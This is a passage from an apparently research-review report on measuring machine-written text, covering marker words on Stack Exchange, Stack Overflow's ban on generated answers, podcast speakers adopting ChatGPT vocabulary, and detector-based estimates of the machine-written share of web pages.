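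The study attributes this to newer models no longer producing the words that became famous. Writers may also have removed those words themselves. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* describes earlier work by Geng and Trotta, who found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people publicised it as a sign of AI, while other marker words kept rising. They attribute this to authors changing how they use the tools. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who kept counting only "delve" would have concluded that model use was falling.

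Holzwarth's team reduces this problem by using a long list with many plain words, such as "these", that few people would think to avoid. But the team chose the words from 2024 abstracts, so the list can miss the habits of later models. People may also adopt the words in their own writing, as studies of speech suggest, which would cause the opposite error. The team says it is unclear which effect is stronger. Both probably grow with time, so the newest estimates are the most vulnerable to these errors.

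### Marker words on 170 Stack Exchange sites

This method is harder to use on question-and-answer sites, because their topics change faster than those of biomedical research. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, analysed 3.8 million answers posted on 170 of the network's sites between January 2019 and March 2024. Liu left out Stack Overflow because it is so large it would have dominated the results, and removed all code before counting words.

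Before reading any of the answers, Liu chose a fixed list of 56 marker words from earlier studies, including "ensure", "crucial" and "furthermore". When Liu instead selected the words whose use had risen most, as Kobak's team did, most of them reflected subjects that had become popular, such as "oxygen", "Egypt" and "marriage".

Liu built 1,000 control lists to find out how much the use of a list of words might rise for other reasons. Each control list replaced every marker word with a random ordinary word that had been about as common. From the second quarter of 2023, the marker words were about 14% above their earlier trend, while the highest of the control lists rose about 7%. The controls also guard against a change in answer length, because longer answers would have made the control words appear in more answers too.

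With other versions of the trend, the marker words rose by 10% to 21%, always more than any control list. Lists of other formal words, such as "however" and "significant", ended slightly below their trends when every site counted equally, so a general shift towards formal writing is unlikely to explain the rise. "Delve" did not rise at all, and the size of the overall rise depends heavily on "ensure". Without that word, the rise was 10%, still more than for any control list.

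These percentages are changes from a low starting point, since only 5.6% of answers in 2021 and 2022 contained any of the marker words. If that share also rose by 14%, it reached 6.4%, a rise of 0.8 percentage points. By that rough calculation, a model helped write at least about 1% of answers. The true share could be many times higher, because the marker words come mainly from studies of scientific writing, and a machine-written answer about a router may contain none of them.

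### Sites where authors revise their own answers

The rise varied widely between sites. Liu compared 15 characteristics that the sites had before ChatGPT and found that the best predictor was "edit share", the proportion of answers from January 2021 to October 2022 that someone revised within 30 days of posting. It explained 17% to 18% of the variation between sites, and no other characteristic explained more than 4%.

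| Sites, by share of answers edited | Rise in marker words relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Least edited third | About 29% |
| Middle third | About 8% |
| Most edited third | None |

The largest rises were mostly on small forums about particular products and technologies, such as the shopping software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero. On Skeptics and Role-playing Games, where people edited more than half of the answers, the marker words did not become more common. Liu also gives a figure of 54% for the least edited third, which counts every site equally and compares the group with its own trend. The 29% figure gives busier sites more weight and subtracts the change in the control words.

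Liu had expected the amount of code on a site to matter most and found the link with editing only by searching through the 15 characteristics. Such a search can turn up a coincidence, so Liu ran several checks. When Liu pretended that ChatGPT had appeared in December 2021, the effect was close to zero. Liu also shuffled the edit shares among the sites at random 2,000 times, and no shuffle produced a link as strong as the real one. When Liu split the sites into random halves 500 times, editing was the strongest predictor in the first half in 97% of the splits, and the result nearly always held in the other half. These checks make a coincidence unlikely, but they can't show why editing and marker words are related.

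The data do not support the explanation that editors removed the models' words. The pattern was stronger among answers that nobody had ever edited. The edits that predicted the pattern were mainly the authors' own. On the median site, authors revised 27% of answers within 30 days, and other users revised 6%. When Liu included both shares in the same regression, authors' edits remained almost as strong a predictor as before, while other people's edits added little. So the result doesn't suggest that people avoided posting machine-written answers because others might correct them.

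People who often revise their own answers may care more about writing them and have less use for a chatbot. The edit share may instead reflect the kind of site. On a small product forum, people often write an answer once to solve a specific problem, and a chatbot's answer may be more useful and more acceptable there. Sites with more editing may also have deleted more machine-written answers early in 2023. Liu found no sign of this but could not see those deletions directly.

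To choose between these explanations, we need to know how many people used a model on each site. In the mixture equation above, the excess of a marker word is $\beta(p_m - p_h)$, which depends on both how much people use models and how often the resulting text contains the word. Suppose that on each of two sites, 6% of human answers contain a marker word. On the first site, models help write 10% of answers, and 26% of those contain the word, so the excess is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percentage points. On the second, models help write 20% of answers, but people reword the text before posting it, so only 16% of those answers contain the word. The excess is again 2 points, although the second site has twice as much model use.

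The most edited sites showed no rise, but people there may have used models often. For a training corpus, the result is still a good reason not to apply one average to the whole network. Liu suggests that more machine-written text may enter such corpora from lightly edited sites than from heavily edited ones, but this has not been tested.

### The ban on generated answers

Many of these sites had rules against machine-written answers during these changes. Stack Overflow's moderators announced a temporary ban on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and people posted thousands of them, far more than volunteers could check. The ban is still in force and also prohibits using a model to reword a human-written answer.

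The company let each site in the network decide its own policy. For example, a moderator of Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, announced in *ChatGPT answers not permitted* that moderators would delete such answers and suspend the accounts that posted them.

Liu's data cannot show whether these bans worked. They exclude Stack Overflow, and Liu had no record of which other sites adopted a ban or when, so sites with bans cannot be compared with sites without them. The sites where marker words did not rise may have had stricter rules, or people there may have had little interest in posting chatbot answers anyway.

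A researcher could collect the missing dates from the list users keep of the sites' AI policies. But a comparison using those dates could still be misleading, because the sites that received the most machine-written answers may have been the first to ban them. Enforcement also changed in May 2023, when the company told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors. According to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, moderators could no longer act against a post merely because it seemed machine-written. Many moderators went on strike from June to August.

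*Unraveling the Impact*, published in *Information Systems Research*, estimates the effect of Stack Overflow's ban on posting ChatGPT answers by comparing the site with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum, before and after the ban. Answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex and received more upvotes, but the site received fewer questions and answers.

Like Kim and colleagues' study of contributors, this one can't cleanly separate the effect of the ban from that of ChatGPT's release a few days earlier. Posting fell on Stack Overflow but not on Reddit's programming forums, so comparing the two would attribute some of ChatGPT's effect to the ban. If the remaining questions were also harder, they would need longer answers with or without a ban. An experiment in the same study, with 440 participants, suggests that people try harder to show their knowledge when a site prohibits AI answers.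 This makes it plausible that the ban had an effect, but the experiment doesn't measure how large that effect was on the real site.

### Longer answers can look more alike

Changes in vocabulary do not show whether people's answers have also become more similar in content. Researchers usually measure similarity by having a language model turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. If $x_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, scaled to length one, the average similarity of $n$ texts is

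$$H = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \cdot x_j$$

The product $x_i \cdot x_j$ is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A rise in $H$ after ChatGPT's release would suggest that people had begun to write more alike.

An earlier study, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026), found such a rise in similarity on two Stack Exchange sites and showed that it came from the length of the answers. Liu and Shu sampled 575,000 answers from eight sites and measured similarity with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences. After ChatGPT's release, similarity rose by 1.62 standard deviations on Super User, a site for computer users, and by 1.63 on Unix & Linux. The average answer also grew, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux.

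Liu and Shu then ran a placebo test. They replaced every answer with a random one of almost the same length, drawn from any of the eight sites and any month, so the replacements had no connection to the original topic, author or date. Similarity still rose, by 1.90 standard deviations on Super User and 2.09 on Unix & Linux. The change in length alone could therefore produce the whole apparent convergence.

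This happens because DeBERTa's embeddings all share a large component. Two randomly chosen answers have a similarity of about 0.93, and the embeddings of longer texts lie closer to the shared direction. When Liu and Shu cut the same long answers to their first ten words, the average similarity fell from 0.955 to 0.902, although the authors and topics were the same.

Shorter texts can also mislead researchers. Liu had reported that comments by conservative users on a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Those comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same length. Because shorter comments score as less similar, measured similarity fell for several years and then levelled off. Liu had compared it with a trend in which the fall continued, so the levelling-off counted as a rise. A placebo test based only on comment length reproduced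 81% of the difference Liu had reported between conservative and liberal users.

Once Liu and Shu compared only texts of similar length, they found no convergence on the technical Stack Exchange sites up to March 2024. Chatbots may still have made the answers longer, but that is different from making people say the same things. Differences in length don't invalidate every study that uses embeddings. Liu and Shu reanalysed an experiment that randomly gave some writers an AI-generated story idea, and those writers' stories were still more alike with all three language models used to measure similarity. Studies that follow a website over time are more vulnerable, because the length of its texts can change for many reasons. Liu and Shu reviewed 12 such studies and could not confirm that any had adjusted its similarity measure for length.

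## Have people begun to use chatbots' words when they speak?

People on science and technology podcasts have begun to use chatbots' words to a modest extent. In the year and a half after ChatGPT's release, they began to say several words typical of ChatGPT more often than earlier trends would predict. Their use of "delve", the best known of these words, has since declined.

Written text can't show whether people have adopted chatbots' words, because the writer may have pasted a chatbot's sentence. When someone says "delve" in an unscripted conversation, they chose the word themselves, whether or not they learned it from a chatbot.

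Hiromu Yakura told Scientific American that the research began when he noticed himself saying "delve" more often, about a year after ChatGPT came out. An early version of the study by Yakura and colleagues used almost 280,000 academic YouTube videos, according to heise online's *Study*. Academics often prepare their talks in writing, possibly with a chatbot's help, so some speakers may have been reading a chatbot's words aloud. The team has since moved its main analysis to podcasts and added an experiment.

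### Scoring words by how much ChatGPT likes them

The team first had to decide which words count as ChatGPT's. They gave about 18,000 scientific abstracts to three of OpenAI's models, with instructions to polish, improve or clarify the text. They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after the editing:

$$\text{GPT score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}$$

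Here $p_{\text{human}}$ is the share of original abstracts that contain the word and $p_{\text{GPT}}$ is the share of edited ones. A word that goes from 1% of abstracts to 10% scores 2.4, and a word whose share doesn't change scores zero. Nobody knows which models and instructions people use, so the team averaged the results under 1,000 random mixtures and took the median score. "Delve" scored highest, at above 4, which means that editing multiplied its odds of appearing by more than 50. "Boast", "meticulous" and "underscore" scored above 2.5.

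The scores come entirely from edited text, so the team chose words without regard to whether people had started saying them more often. This avoids the problem Liu had on Stack Exchange, where the words whose use had grown most mainly reflected popular topics.

### Finding unscripted conversation

The podcasts came from a public catalogue of about 4.4 million series. The team sampled 1.4 million English-language episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept only those with at least two speakers who took turns at least four times in a ten-minute slice, which removed monologues but not scripted dialogue.

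To find scripted dialogue, three people rated how spontaneous clips from 399 episodes sounded. They listened for hesitations, repetitions, corrections and filler words such as "um", which people rarely produce when reading aloud. The team trained a classifier on these ratings and kept the episodes it scored as spontaneous, which left 824,634 episodes with 737,083 hours of talk. The classifier was about 90% accurate at the chosen cut-off.

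### "Delve" and its counterfactual

The team built a synthetic control for each word from a weighted mix of other words. For "delve", they first removed the 20 words closest to it in meaning and the half of the vocabulary with GPT scores furthest from zero. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose use had most resembled that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT, then chose the weights that gave the best match. Five words, "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars", make up 82% of the total weight.

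The table shows how much the use of "delve" differed from this counterfactual during months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release and from November 2025 to April 2026.

| Podcast category | Months 13–18 (95% interval) | Placebo p | Latest six months (95% interval) | Placebo p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22% to +63%) | 0.01 | −15% (−35% to +8%) | 0.25 |
| Education | +32% (−5% to +75%) | 0.06 | −11% (−40% to +31%) | 0.49 |
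| Business | +31% (0% to +67%) | 0.04 | −30% (−50% to +3%) | 0.07 |
| Broad sample of all categories | +9% (−15% to +32%) | 0.22 | −35% (−57% to −7%) | 0.05 |
| Sports | −7% (−40% to +41%) | 0.66 | −38% (−68% to +13%) | 0.21 |

In science and technology, "delve" ranked first in a placebo test against 100 donor words, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The evidence of a rise is weaker in education and business, and neither sports nor the broad sample shows a clear rise. This order is consistent with people learning the word from ChatGPT or from text it had edited, since people who discuss science and technology probably see more of both. But the intervals overlap so much that the order is only suggestive.

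Even without the ten science and technology podcasts that used "delve" most, the word became about 1.5 times as common as before, so a few hosts who favour it don't explain the result.

### Thirty-six favourite words

A rise in one word could be an accident, so the team repeated the analysis for 3,535 word stems (a stem groups forms such as "delve" and "delving") in science and technology podcasts. For each stem, they fitted a line to the monthly gap between the word and its synthetic control and let the slope change when ChatGPT came out:

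$$\text{gap}_t = \alpha + \beta_{\text{pre}}\,t + \beta_{\text{post}}\,\max(0,\ t - T) + \varepsilon_t$$

$T$ is the release date, $t$ is time in years, and $\beta_{\text{post}}$ is the change in slope. Before the release, the slopes were close to zero, as they should be if the controls tracked the words properly.

Among the 36 stems with the highest GPT scores, 28 sped up after the release, 13 of them by more than chance would easily explain. The slope rose by an average of 0.030 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 7% more use per year. The average was still 0.027 without "delve", and random groups of 36 stems rarely exceeded 0.013. The speed-up is small and appears only among the words most characteristic of ChatGPT. After 18 months, a typical word in this group would be about 11% more common than without the change.

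Testing this average against the 28 false release dates mentioned earlier gives a p-value of 0.034, the lowest possible with 28 comparisons. This probably overstates the strength of the test, because the 28 results are far from independent. The false dates are a month apart and each uses three and a half years of data, so neighbouring dates share nearly all their data.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied 1,326 episodes of 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers from before and after 2022. In the 22 million words of transcript, the combined frequency of 20 words already associated with chatbots rose by about 23%, while that of 87 words with similar meanings rose by a statistically insignificant 3%.

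"Delve" rose by 47% in their data, close to the 44% that Yakura's team found, but the change wasn't statistically significant because there were only about 30 uses before and 50 after. The word went from roughly one use in 20 episodes to one in 14, a rise that is hard for a listener to notice.

The two studies' results conflict for other words. "Crucial" is one of the 13 words that clearly rose in the larger study, but its use fell by 25% in the smaller one. Anderson and colleagues compared raw frequencies and did not estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, so a word that was already declining would show a fall even if ChatGPT slowed the decline. The mix of speakers also changed. Lex Fridman's show supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so his habits had more influence on the later figures.

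### Why "delve" fell back

By the winter of 2025–26, "delve" had lost its whole gain in science and technology podcasts. Its use was an estimated 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT, but the interval runs from −35% to +8%, so it may just have returned to that level. Only the broad sample gives moderately good evidence that it fell lower. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their expected levels, so speakers did not drop all the words ChatGPT overuses.

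Newer ChatGPT models use "delve" much less than older ones. In edited abstracts, GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds of the word by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo by 100 and GPT-4o by 40. GPT-5, released in August 2025, multiplies them by 0.7, so it uses the word slightly less than people do. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* attributes the fall of "delve" in research papers to such changes in the models. People might have said the word less because they came across it less.

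Less exposure to "delve" could return its use to the old level but would not easily push it lower. People might have copied GPT-5's low use of the word, but Yakura's team found no decline in speech among the words that ChatGPT uses less than people do. If "delve" fell below its counterfactual, some speakers were probably avoiding it because it had become known as a sign of AI. Since people can avoid a word they never picked up, this could also explain why "delve" fell in the broad sample without first rising clearly there.

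Two other findings suggest that people treat "delve" differently from other marker words. In an exploratory online study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* found signs that participants reacted differently to "delve" than to the other words. Anderson and colleagues report that its rate in biomedical abstracts fell from about 22 per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025, months before GPT-5. But GPT-4o already used "delve" much less than GPT-3.5 had, so the drop could have come either from people avoiding the word or from chatbots producing it less.

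It is too soon to know how long the other words will last. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of them, but the podcast data end less than nine months after its release.

### An experiment with mugs and cups

The podcast study can't show that any particular speaker learned a word from a chatbot, so the team ran an experiment with 496 people recruited online. They preregistered it, publishing their plan before collecting data.

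Each participant played a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The participant saw six pictures, typed questions to find out which one the chatbot had been shown, then described that picture aloud. For each participant, the team randomly picked one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "repair" and "fix", and secretly instructed the chatbot to use those words. After 12 rounds, participants spent three minutes on number and spatial puzzles. They then described three new pictures aloud for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present.

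In these descriptions, participants used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time, a difference of 36 percentage points before rounding. Because the words were assigned at random, neither the participants' earlier preferences nor a general trend in English can explain the difference. Only 15 of the 496 participants said they had noticed anything about the chatbot's word choice.

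The game itself may explain part of the effect, because participants were describing pictures for another player and had reason to reuse terms that had already worked. At the end, the team showed them pictures and asked which of the two words they would prefer to use. They chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When they had described pictures freely and used one of the two words, it was the chatbot's in about 72% of cases (58/81). Their preference was smaller when they could see both words, which suggests that they sometimes used the chatbot's word in their descriptions because it came to mind first.

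*Lexical alignment in triadic communication* describes a theory that speakers reuse a partner's words because hearing them recently makes them easier to produce. If so, the effect could fade quickly, but the paper's experiment tested people only minutes after the conversation. *Lexical alignment persists across a 12 h interval* (Qiu, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tested people later. Its 82 participants still favoured a partner's words 12 hours after a picture-matching task, whether or not they had slept. That study was about social memory rather than chatbots, and 12 hours is much shorter than the months over which "delve" became more common on podcasts.

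The chatbot in the experiment was also instructed never to repeat a participant's own word for something, whereas ordinary chatbots constantly repeat their users' words. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) measured how much more likely each side of a conversation was to use a common noun just after the other side had used it. In English conversations with ChatGPT, the increase was 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. Between two people, it was 10 to 13 points. People therefore seem to pick up ChatGPT's words about as readily as another person's, but ChatGPT often adopts theirs first, which leaves them fewer new words to pick up.

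The evidence is mixed on whether people copy a partner's language more when they believe it is a machine. According to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), older experiments found that people copied a partner's words more when they believed it was a computer. They may have been adjusting to a machine they thought understood little. A 2025 experiment with spoken conversation found that people copied sentence structures less when they believed the same partner was artificial.

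### Did ChatGPT change the donor words too?

The estimate for podcasts assumes that ChatGPT did not affect how often people say "arc", "dose" or "Mars". The team can't prove this, and some small effect is likely. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that 13% of about 72,000 words in scientific writing had changed significantly in frequency since ChatGPT's release, some because research topics had changed. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* found that many words outside its list of markers also became more common. By contrast, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) concludes that models have affected selected words rather than the whole vocabulary.

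Contamination alone could explain the 44% gap for "delve" only if ChatGPT had made people say the donor words 31% less (1/1.44 − 1). That is hard to believe of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, especially since even the words it avoids did not become rarer in speech. The team also tried four other versions of the analysis. Using the whole vocabulary as possible donors gave a placebo p of 0.05, and using only ten donors gave 0.09, the lowest value possible with so few.

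Events unrelated to ChatGPT could be a bigger problem. "Vaccine", "virus" and "pandemic" were among the words that declined most on these podcasts after 2022, and "dose" has a fifth of the weight in the control for "delve". The control averages the logarithms of the donors' frequencies, so if "dose" became 30% rarer as people stopped discussing vaccines, the counterfactual would fall by about 7%, and the true effect on "delve" would be 34% rather than 44%. The rise would still be substantial, but the estimate is less exact than it looks because it depends mainly on five donor words.

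### Other ways to get the same rise

The most serious alternative explanation may be that some otherwise spontaneous episodes contain scripted passages. The classifier uses only the middle twelve and a half minutes of each episode, but the retained episodes average 54 minutes of talk, so the transcripts seem to include the openings and advertisements. The team counts how many episodes contain a word, so one sentence read from a chatbot's draft, such as "today we delve into black holes", would add an episode to the count. If hosts began to write their introductions with ChatGPT in 2023, "delve" could appear in more episodes even if no one had adopted it in their own speech. Counting only words from the screened middle of each episode would test this. The smaller podcast study has the same weakness, since Anderson and colleagues could not remove every advertisement or prepared question.

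Speakers could also have learned the words from other people. A scientist who never uses ChatGPT may read "meticulous" in a paper that a colleague edited with it, or hear the word from a podcast guest, and start saying it. ChatGPT would still be the origin, but the podcast data cannot distinguish this indirect influence from direct use. The data also cannot fully rule out that the trend began among people. Anderson and colleagues note that many marker words were already becoming more common before 2022, so ChatGPT may have amplified a trend instead of starting one. A synthetic control can account for a steady earlier rise, but not for one that would have sped up without ChatGPT.

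Media attention probably explains little of the rise. Once "delve" became famous, podcasters discussed it as a word that chatbots overuse, and the counts may include some of those mentions. But use of the other 35 stems that chatbots favour accelerated almost as much on average, and most of them got far less publicity.

Transcription errors are also an unlikely cause. The team used the same speech-recognition model for every episode, so its errors should be similar in 2019 and 2024. They did not use YouTube's own transcripts, in which "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its software. They also had a language model check the meaning of each favourite word in context, so that the count for "swift" would not include mentions of Taylor Swift.

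Machine-made podcasts came too late to explain the main result, which covers the period up to May 2024. Google's NotebookLM made two-voice shows easy to generate in autumn 2024 (Scientific American, *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?*, 2024). Such shows could have entered the later data, but the spontaneity filter should have removed many of them. Language Log's *AI Spontaneities?* (2026) argues that artificial voices are getting better at imitating fluent reading but still can't imitate spontaneous conversation.

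### Borrowed words and borrowed beliefs

Anderson and colleagues worry about a "seep-in" effect, in which people absorb a chatbot's political or ethical leanings as unconsciously as its vocabulary. Yakura's team also asks what else might spread this way. Neither study measured beliefs, and there are good reasons not to treat people's use of a chatbot's words as evidence that they have adopted its opinions.

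Whether chatbots change the opinions people express is a separate question from whether they change the words people use, and it needs its own experiments. Two podcast guests can both "delve into" immigration and reach opposite conclusions. Participants had little reason to resist switching between words like "cup" and "mug", because the team chose pairs in which both words were familiar and equally formal. But an opinion has to fit with a person's other opinions, experience and loyalties, and people often notice when someone is trying to change it.

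Yakura and colleagues argue that human language can no longer serve as an independent safeguard against model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety when developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' output. Their results support this claim for the use of a few dozen words, but not for the content of what people say.

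## How much of the web is now machine-written, and how does that text differ?

By August 2026, language models had written or edited roughly a quarter of crawlable web pages with a reasonable amount of text. Among recently published English pages, the share is probably between a third and a half. Machine-written pages are more alike and more cheerful than other pages, but this may partly reflect the kinds of site that use language models.

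These figures come from detectors which, like the one for code on GitHub, score each text for signs of machine writing.

### Three estimates from 2026

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. Its sample for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 contains English pages that the Archive had just captured for the first time, with at most one page per site.

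| Study | Pages counted | Date | Machine-written share | Corrected for detector error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% | Yes |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% | Yes |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
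| Dolezal and colleagues | English sites new to the Internet Archive | Mid-2025 | 35% | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether estimates count only new pages or all pages in a crawl, which include many old ones. If 30% of the pages online were newer than ChatGPT, and models had written 35% of those, machine-written pages would make up about 10% of the total.

The two 35% figures cover different periods, so they agree less closely than they seem to. Dolezal's team measured what was new in mid-2025, while Pew's figure covers everything published between December 2022 and July 2026. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date in their code. Those pages are probably more often news and blog articles than shop pages or company profiles, so Pew's 35% may not hold for new pages in general.

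### From flagged pages to a true share

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written pages that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. If $\theta$ is the true share of machine-written pages, the share it flags is

$$\text{flagged} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

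The first part is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, the general form of the earlier calculation for AI-written code:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{flagged} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector flags 10% of pages and has a specificity of 0.99, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages. If it catches 90% of machine-written pages (a sensitivity of 0.9), their true share is 0.09/0.89, or about 10%. If it catches only 60%, the true share is 0.09/0.59, or about 15%. Specificity matters even more when most pages are human-written. With a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.9, about half of the flagged pages could be false alarms, and the true share would be about 6%.

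Visokay's team estimated specificity from the 30 snapshots made before 2022, where almost every flag had to be a mistake. Their main detector, Pangram's free Open Pangram model, flagged 4.5% of these old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. Without a correction, more than a quarter of bilingual pages would seem machine-written years before ChatGPT. Pangram's commercial detector confirmed these were mistakes. It flagged two of 20,100 sampled old pages, while the free model flagged 1,593.

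Sensitivity is harder to estimate because nobody has a large set of web pages known to be machine-written, so the team used collections of test texts. Open Pangram detected between 66% and 100% of the English texts that a model had written or edited, depending on the collection. It detected 36% of those in other languages, which came from models of about 2023.

The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% depends on the assumption that these error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of the model with that assumption gave 22% to 24%, and a version with no shift gave 28%. But when the team let specificity keep changing in a smaller trial, estimates of the latest share ranged from 9% to 22%, and the team could not tell from the data which version was right.

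As with code, some of the newly flagged text may be by people who now write more like models. The changes measured in speech are much too small to suggest that this explains most of the rise, but the true uncertainty is probably several points wider than the interval.

The team ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English. The correction divides by a measure of how much better a detector is than chance, and for Binoculars on real web pages that measure was close to zero. The estimate therefore relies almost entirely on Open Pangram.

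### Why Pew's figure is so much lower

The estimates for English pages, 33% and 10%, are far apart even though both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Correcting for detector error explains little of the gap. The values that Visokay's team fitted imply that the detector catches about 93% of machine-written English pages from after 2021. At that rate, the machine-written pages it misses and the human-written pages it wrongly flags nearly cancel out.

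Visokay's team and Pew counted different pages. Visokay's team kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of crawled pages. This removed login screens, menus and other pages with little to read, which Pew kept. If none of the discarded pages were machine-written, and English pages were discarded at the average rate, the 33% would fall to 19% of all English pages.

Pew and Visokay's team also gave the detector different text. Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which can mix an article with the menus and footers around it, while Visokay's team extracted the main text first. A detector may rate a machine-written article as less machine-written when a site's old menus surround it. Hugging Face found the ready-made files a poor starting point for training data.

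Visokay's team estimates that Open Pangram would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they had neither extracted the main text nor dropped short pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% lies below it. Pew's stricter cut-off may explain the remaining gap. Pew counted a page only if it scored at least 0.2 out of 1, which wrongly flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% in the Visokay study. The Visokay study's looser cut-off probably catches more pages that a model only lightly edited.

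Both definitions are valid, but the one Visokay's team used is closer to what a model learns from, because developers also extract the main text and discard pages with very little of it.

### Has the growth levelled off?

Two sources suggest that the machine-written share of new material has stopped rising. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing firm Graphite ran 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl through three commercial detectors. A year after ChatGPT's release, 36% of new articles were mostly machine-written, and after two years 48% were. The share stayed close to 50% from early 2025 to March 2026.

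The other source, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), counts whole sites where a model wrote most of the prose, judging each by 15 of its pages. Such sites made up 2.0% of those first archived in late 2022, 25.0% in the first half of 2025, and 20.9% in early 2026.

The dip is probably a detection error. He and Govindan used Binoculars, which works better when it combines many pages from one site but often misses text from the newest models. Their method missed all 67 sites they made with the website builder Wix in September 2026, and all the test sites written by GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. They therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. Pangram's commercial detector found all 67 Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

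Missed AI text is less likely to explain Graphite's plateau, because its detectors missed on average less than 2% of test articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Yet Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up. The machine-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

If machine-written text makes up a steady share of new pages, its share of all pages can still rise, but the rise can't easily speed up. Suppose new pages replace 20% of the web each year and half of them are machine-written. When 2% of the web is machine-written, the total rises by 0.20 × (50 − 2), or 9.6 points a year. When the total reaches 20%, it rises by only 6 points a year. Something else must have changed to make the rise speed up.

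One possibility is that machine-written sites add pages faster. He and Govindan studied sites in Bing's search results that existed before ChatGPT's release. The Internet Archive captured 2.3 times as many new pages per site after the release as before it on sites where models now write most of the text, and 0.7 times as many on the other sites. These figures are medians and depend partly on how often the Archive visits a site. Graphite also counted only articles and lists, so it would miss growth in product descriptions and company pages.

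### Mostly small sites, English and .com

Visokay's team ranked domains by PageRank, which scores a site by how many other sites link to it and how well linked those sites are. The top group includes the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union. The bottom group, which holds nine-tenths of all domains, includes a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

| Pages in August 2026 | Machine-written share |
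|---|---|
| On the most linked domains | 11.6% |
| On the least linked domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 50–149 words | 15.2% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |

The two least linked of the six groups account for 79% of the growth in the machine-written share since December 2021, mainly because they hold 71% of the pages. With the mix of pages held fixed, the share also rose faster in these two groups, by 24 points compared with 16 in the other four.

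Differences in language, length and links explain only part of the gap between domain types. After adjusting for them, the team still estimates 26.4% for .com and about 7% for .edu and .gov. Pew's shares are lower but follow the same order, with 9% for .com, 5% for .org and about 1% for .edu and .gov in early 2026.

The estimate for pages without English is the least certain, because only one detector scored them and it misses many machine-written texts in other languages. Other reasonable versions of the model give estimates between 13% and 18%. English pages had the higher share in every version, but the other figure combines all remaining languages, so the share for French or Japanese could differ from it.

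The difference by length matters for training because developers measure a corpus in tokens rather than pages. If long pages are more often machine-written, machine-written text makes up a larger share of the tokens than of the pages. But the study counts a whole page as machine-written even if a model only edited a person's writing.

### How filtering can change the share

The share of machine-written pages in a crawl can differ widely from the share in a training corpus, because developers discard most of what the crawler collects. If a crawl has a machine-written share $p$, and machine-written pages are $r$ times as likely as human ones to survive filtering, the share afterwards is

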